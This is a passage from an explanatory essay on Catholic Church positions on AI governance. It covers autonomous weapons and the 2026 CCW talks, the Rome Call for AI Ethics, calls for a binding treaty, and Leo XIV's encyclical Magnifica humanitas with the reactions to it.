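Anderson and Waxman also doubted that a ban would restrain the countries most likely to abuse these weapons. Cheating would be easy, since an army could make a supervised drone autonomous with a software update. But states did agree in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The 1997 landmine treaty has a more mixed record. It made the use of mines harder to justify, even though Russia, China and the United States never joined, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because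 of the threat from Russia. A ban can therefore change what most armies buy, though countries may abandon it when they feel threatened by a neighbour.

### Three weapons

In its November paper, the Holy See proposed a more exact rule than Francis had. The rule would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose use can be expected to cause accidental casualties, and regulate all other autonomous weapons.

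Many navies use the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself, because a crew would have only seconds to react. It fits the experts' description of an autonomous weapon, but a missile has nobody on board, so the machine is not choosing to take a life. Human control means that an officer decides when to switch on the automatic mode, knows what else is in range, and can stop the gun. An incident in the 1991 Gulf War shows why this control matters. The Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of decoy material released by the battleship *Missouri* and hit the battleship with four rounds. The Holy See's words about accidental casualties could rule out using the automatic mode near an airport or a fishing fleet.

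Suppose an officer sends a drone to an area with orders to attack anyone whose shape, heat and movement match those of an armed man. The officer chose the profile, but he never decided anything about the particular man the drone kills, who may be a farmer with a spade. Francis's sentence and the Holy See's rule both forbid this weapon. Human control would require a person to look at each individual before the strike, and the drone would then no longer be autonomous. Under this rule, a drone that loses radio contact has to break off its attack, even though armies want autonomy most when the enemy jams the link.

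A ban on autonomous weapons might not cover a system in which software draws up a list of people to kill and an officer approves each name in seconds, because a human does intervene. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a system called Lavender, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined targets independently.

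The officer is in much the same position as a judge who always follows the risk score. To have real control, he would need time, evidence from outside the software, and the freedom to refuse without damaging his career. Even that may not be enough. Balthasar (2026) argues in *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds* that people must oversee such a system throughout its life, not just at the moment of attack. By the time the officer sees a name, other people have already decided which data to train the software on and how many mistakes to tolerate.

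### Leo XIV and the Geneva conference

Leo XIV's wording covers the hurried officer better than Francis's. In his May 2026 encyclical, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026), Leo ruled out leaving any decision to kill to "opaque or automated processes" and wanted human control to be effective, self-aware and responsible. An officer who approves a name without being able to check it has arguably still left the decision to an opaque process.

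On 30 October 2026, two weeks before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, Leo appealed directly to the states that would attend. Silverman reported in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026) that he said AI must be "disarmed" and people should reject some of its applications when necessary. ABC Color's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas* (2026) adds that he asked for concrete measures to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. He did not repeat Francis's "ultimately". In its paper for the conference, the Holy See supported him by calling for the moratorium and the prohibition. InfoVaticana reports that its diplomats also revived a 2021 proposal for an international organisation to oversee AI.

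The conference opened on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Ireland and four other countries had proposed that it launch treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority supported a plan to agree a binding protocol by 2028. But any country can block a decision in the CCW. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for new rules, says supporters kept weakening the text to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and neither was in the text an hour and a half later.

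States agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Activists blamed both Russia and the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked formal negotiations. This fits Løvold's account, in which Russia made the final refusal after the Americans had helped to weaken earlier drafts.

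Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a significant achievement but acknowledged that people might focus on its shortcomings. The Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold thinks that governments serious about a ban will now have to pursue it outside the CCW, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Supporters of the landmine treaty did this in the 1990s and got their treaty within about a year, without the countries that had the largest stocks of mines.

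## From voluntary principles to a binding treaty on AI

A ban on autonomous weapons would not affect most uses of AI, such as sorting loan applications at banks or ranking job candidates for employers. For these uses, Francis first supported a voluntary code that companies could sign. In December 2023 he also asked states to adopt a treaty.

### Algor-ethics

The code is based on an idea Francis called algor-ethics, a blend of "algorithm" and "ethics". In the peace message, he described it as a way of developing algorithms in which values guide the technology. He wanted ethical review to begin with the first research and continue through experiments, design, production, distribution and marketing, an approach often called ethics by design.

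Suppose a company is building software to rank job applicants. Its researchers would first ask whether past hiring is a fair guide to who would do the job well. The designers would decide which facts about an applicant the program may use, and the testers would compare its scores for men and women. The sales staff would turn away a customer who wanted to reject applicants without anyone reading their applications. If the company held its only ethical review just before launch, it would already have spent the money and be reluctant to start again.

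Francis told the G7 that people who disagree about which values come first can still find shared principles. A Catholic and an atheist may both think that an applicant rejected by software deserves an explanation, though for different reasons. Conflicts between agreed principles are harder to resolve. For example, to find out whether the software is unfair to an ethnic minority, the company has to record applicants' ethnicity, which a strict view of privacy would forbid. Francis wanted engineers to face such questions early, but he did not say how to answer them.

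### What the Rome Call asks of its signatories

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) was the first attempt to get companies to adopt algor-ethics. Five people signed it in Rome on 28 February: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia for the Academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister of innovation. Francis was ill that day, and Paglia read his speech for him. Francis never signed it, but Vatican News (2021) reports that he endorsed it, and he praised it again at the G7.

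After short chapters on ethics, education and rights come six principles:

- Transparency: people must be able to understand AI systems.
- Inclusion: the systems must take everyone's needs into account and discriminate against nobody.
- Responsibility: someone must always answer for what a machine does.
- Impartiality: the systems must not follow or create bias.
- Reliability: they must work reliably.
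- Security and privacy: they must be secure and respect their users' privacy.

Jewish and Muslim leaders, including representatives of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics at the Vatican in January 2023. Leaders of Asian religions, including Buddhists and Hindus, signed it in July 2024 in Hiroshima, which an atomic bomb had destroyed in 1945. These signatures support Francis's claim that people can accept the principles without sharing Catholic beliefs. Religious bodies build very little AI, but they run many schools and hospitals that buy it, and could refuse products that violate the principles.

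On the Rome Call website, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the six principles. In the 2020 text, which is softer, the sponsors express a "desire to work together" to promote them. Neither version makes anyone responsible for checking compliance. Signatories do not have to publish a report, and they face no penalty for ignoring the principles.

The transparency principle shows how little the voluntary principles bind anyone. Engineers often cannot trace how a neural network reached its result, so on a strict reading Microsoft and IBM breach the principle whenever they sell a large language model. But its longer wording says that systems must be explainable "in principle", so they can still claim to comply.

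Microsoft also gave up little by signing. It had already published six AI principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The Rome Call's principles are nearly the same.

The clearest policy changes by signatories had causes other than the Rome Call. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, a technology for which the Rome Call had urged new regulation. But it did so during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and its chief executive explained the decision as a matter of racial justice. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit that had used them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. The Rome Call makes nobody responsible for checking what signatories do, and Microsoft acted after journalists at *The Guardian* exposed the arrangement.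 The company cited its own terms of service.

Critics had doubts from the start. On the day of the signing, Fortune (2020) reported that Microsoft and IBM also belonged to the Partnership on AI, a group with its own ethical principles, and that some critics accused the group of using its influence to weaken government regulation. Google, Facebook and Amazon were also members but had not signed in Rome. On this view, companies sign pledges for publicity, and perhaps to persuade politicians that a law is unnecessary.

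Smith said in The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) that Microsoft's signature affirmed its commitment to develop and deploy AI with a clear focus on ethics. A year later, in a statement published by the FAO, he said the Rome Call helped promote a thoughtful and inclusive conversation about technology and society. That may well be true, but promoting a conversation falls well short of ensuring compliance with the Call's principles.

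The Rome Call itself gives its signatories a better defence. It states that legal regulation is in some cases "absolutely indispensable" and calls for a possible "duty of explanation" towards people affected by an algorithm. If Microsoft, a signatory, lobbies against such a law, a legislator can quote this back to it. Signing the Rome Call is weak evidence that a company behaves well, but it need not get in the way of regulation.

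### Why Francis wanted a treaty

By the end of 2023 Francis was asking for more than pledges. In the second part of the peace message, he asked for new or stronger bodies to examine ethical problems and protect the rights of people who use AI or are affected by it, because he would not rely on designers' good intentions. He feared that producers could evade their obligations to the community as automated decisions became harder to follow. He also wanted makers, the organisations that deploy AI and public authorities to bear clear legal responsibility for systems that manipulate people's choices.

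Competition is another reason for binding rules, though Francis did not spell it out. If one company spends six months testing its hiring software for bias and its rival spends none, the rival gets to market first. The careful company's executives may be sincere and still cut the testing next time. A law that requires both companies to test removes this disadvantage. The same problem can arise between countries, since a government may fear that strict rules will drive companies abroad.

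In the eighth part, Francis urged nations to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI "in its many forms". States would still regulate AI at home, while international organisations would help them reach agreements and coordinate enforcement. He wanted the rules to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and asked that the poor and powerless have a say in them.

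Francis left most of the treaty's difficult details to others. Earlier in the message he noted that scientists have no single definition of AI, and he did not offer one, so negotiators would have to decide whether the term covers a simple formula for scoring mortgage applications. He did not list practices to forbid or name an organisation to run the treaty. He also did not say whether inspectors could enter a company's laboratory, or what would happen to a government that let its companies break the rules.

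Governments that support a treaty may still disagree about every one of these points, though a pope's appeal to the whole world can reasonably be too short to settle them. A treaty covering all AI would probably have to be vague, because the dangers of a chatbot for children have little in common with those of software that reads X-rays. States could more easily enforce a narrower treaty, such as one on testing the most powerful models, but it would not help someone whose bank uses AI to refuse him a mortgage.

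States could agree to this general treaty without banning autonomous weapons, or the other way round.

At the G7 in June 2024, Francis offered the leaders a voluntary code, the Rome Call, and did not repeat his call for a general treaty. He presented the code as a platform that cultures, religions, international organisations and large corporations could all support. He also asked the leaders for "healthy politics", meaning politics that looks beyond immediate interests to the long-term common good. He may have thought that a more modest request would get further with that audience, but those leaders could have started treaty negotiations.

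### Diplomacy and the Vatican's own rules

In September 2023, before the peace message, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's equivalent of a foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that the Holy See supported creating an international organisation for AI. The organisation would help countries exchange scientific knowledge for peaceful uses, which is also one of the tasks of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency also carries out inspections, which are possible partly because uranium is rare and measurable. Software is much easier to copy and hide, although the data centres that train the largest models are not.

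Francis continued to speak about AI in the last months of his life. In January 2025 he warned the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI could worsen a "crisis of truth", and asked governments and businesses to examine how each use of it affects human dignity. The following month he wrote to President Emmanuel Macron for the AI summit in Paris, praising efforts to begin a political process that would protect people from misuse of the technology. The United States and Britain declined to sign even the summit's non-binding declaration.

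Vatican City adopted its own binding rules on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2025. They forbid uses of AI that discriminate against people or manipulate them in harmful ways. Courts may use AI for research and to organise their work, but only a judge may interpret the law, which is close to what Francis had wanted for the prisoner seeking home confinement. The Vatican has fewer than a thousand residents and no AI industry, so nobody there had much to lose by agreeing to the rules. But unlike the Rome Call, they have legal force and a five-member commission that monitors how they work.

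### The treaty that exists, and the talks at the UN

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the closest thing to the treaty Francis asked for. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted the convention in May 2024 after negotiations that included the Holy See. It opened the convention for signature that September, including to countries outside Europe. Countries that join must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the systems' life, and must give people a remedy for serious harm.

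The convention is binding and covers many kinds of AI, as Francis wanted. But it excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. They must apply its rules to public bodies but may choose other measures to address the risks from private companies. The member countries meet at a conference to review how the convention is working, and no international court or inspector enforces it.

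The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it had not met that condition a year after the first signatures. The United States signed under President Biden, but in September 2025 a senior Trump administration official told the UN Security Council that his country rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A treaty without the United States could still bind American companies when they sell in countries that have joined, though it would not cover their work in their own laboratories.

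In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting was planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments compare policies, but neither has a mandate to write a treaty. An advisory body that included Francis's adviser Paolo Benanti had proposed both a year earlier. It had also considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one for the time being. In July 2026 the Holy See again stressed the need for international cooperation, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*.

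### Leo XIV and *Magnifica humanitas*

Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, who responded to the first great industrial revolution in his encyclical *Rerum novarum* (1891). He said the Church now had to respond to another industrial revolution and to AI, which posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. Leo XIII defended private property, but he also supported workers' associations. He held that an employer does wrong by paying a wage too low to live on, even if the worker agrees to it, because someone with no other way to eat has not agreed freely.

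Leo XIV signed *Magnifica humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, and published it ten days later. Like Francis, he regards technology as a human product that people can use well or badly and wants governments to regulate it. Fortune (2026) reports that he wants developers to work for the common good rather than for profit.

Leo goes further than Francis on corporate power. Francis had asked in general terms who holds the power of technology. Leo writes of "new monopolies of AI" and says that large companies, rather than states, control the platforms, data and computing power that other people depend on. He argues that these companies should not impose their rules on everyone else in secret. Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, had described a similar problem, which he calls "technological power without governance". Risse also welcomes Leo's treatment of data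 as a common good, which extends the Catholic teaching that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone.

The launch made some people doubt this message. Leo sat on a panel with Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported criticism that the Vatican was tacitly endorsing the company. According to PBS, the Vatican invited Anthropic as part of a decade of dialogue with Silicon Valley. The Rome Call had raised the same suspicion, but this time the company attended the launch of a text that calls for outsiders to regulate it.

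The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made the most detailed economic objection. *The Vatican’s “AI Monopolies” Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026) points to newer companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which compete with Google and Meta, and to rivalry in cloud computing and increasingly in chips. This is a good point about antitrust law, and "monopolies" is a careless word for such a market. But it does not answer Leo's broader complaint, because half a dozen companies can compete fiercely for customers while the public has no say in what any of them builds.

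ITIF also argues against the pope using the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which holds that higher authorities should not take over what individuals, families and local bodies can do for themselves. The think tank therefore finds it curious that Leo wants international rules. The principle does count against a treaty on everything, since a country can deal with unfair mortgage software by itself. But a country cannot do much about a powerful model that a company abroad has released for anyone to download, and subsidiarity allows a higher authority to act where lower ones cannot. A Catholic could consistently want a treaty on such models and leave mortgage software to national parliaments.

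People also disagree about the timing. ITIF thinks it is too soon to know whether markets and national laws will fail, and notes that Leo XIII wrote after more than a century of industrial change. National Catholic Reporter sees the early date as an advantage because the encyclical can still influence how the industry develops. Early rules may well be clumsy, but the delay in Leo's time badly hurt factory workers.

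David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, praised Leo's concern for dignity but feared that governments would use powers granted in the name of safety to censor and watch their citizens. Francis had shared this worry and criticised surveillance and social credit systems in the peace message. Writing limits on governments into the same laws would address it. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, offered little argument and insulted the pope, saying that by calling for regulation he was acting as a "Chinese communist agent".

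Others thought Leo had asked for too little. Cusack (2026), in *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age*, quotes *The New York Times* calling the encyclical "disappointingly mild". Hurley (2026), in *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, considers whether a Church with that record should advise anyone on oversight. He thinks Leo understands those failures, and notes that the pope thanks journalists for helping the Church to reform. The Church's own history is arguably a strong reason not to let powerful institutions police themselves.

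The encyclical has had some political effect. Bill Gates wrote in August 2026 that it lays "a strong foundation for the work that needs to be done", and Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, read two paragraphs aloud at a press conference. Ro Khanna, the congressman for part of Silicon Valley, met Leo and then wrote to the heads of eight technology companies to ask how they would align their products with the encyclical, though the companies are free to ignore him. Elham Tabassi, who directs AI research at the Brookings Institution, doubted from the start that the text would drive legislation, but she thought it could influence the debate.

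Leo seems to share some of that frustration. He made his October 2026 appeal on weapons in a speech to AI researchers and other experts at a Vatican meeting. The Academy for Life organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports him as saying that the principles are already known but the world lacks institutions to put them into practice. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight, and remedies for people whom AI has harmed.

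Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* adds that the lack of progress made Leo uneasy. He also opposed giving AI systems legal personality, because companies could hide behind them and leave injured people to deal with a "faceless entity". This position is more specific than anything in Francis's appeal for a treaty, and a legislature could act on it now. But Leo said the right international institutions still had to be found, nearly three years after Francis left the same question open.
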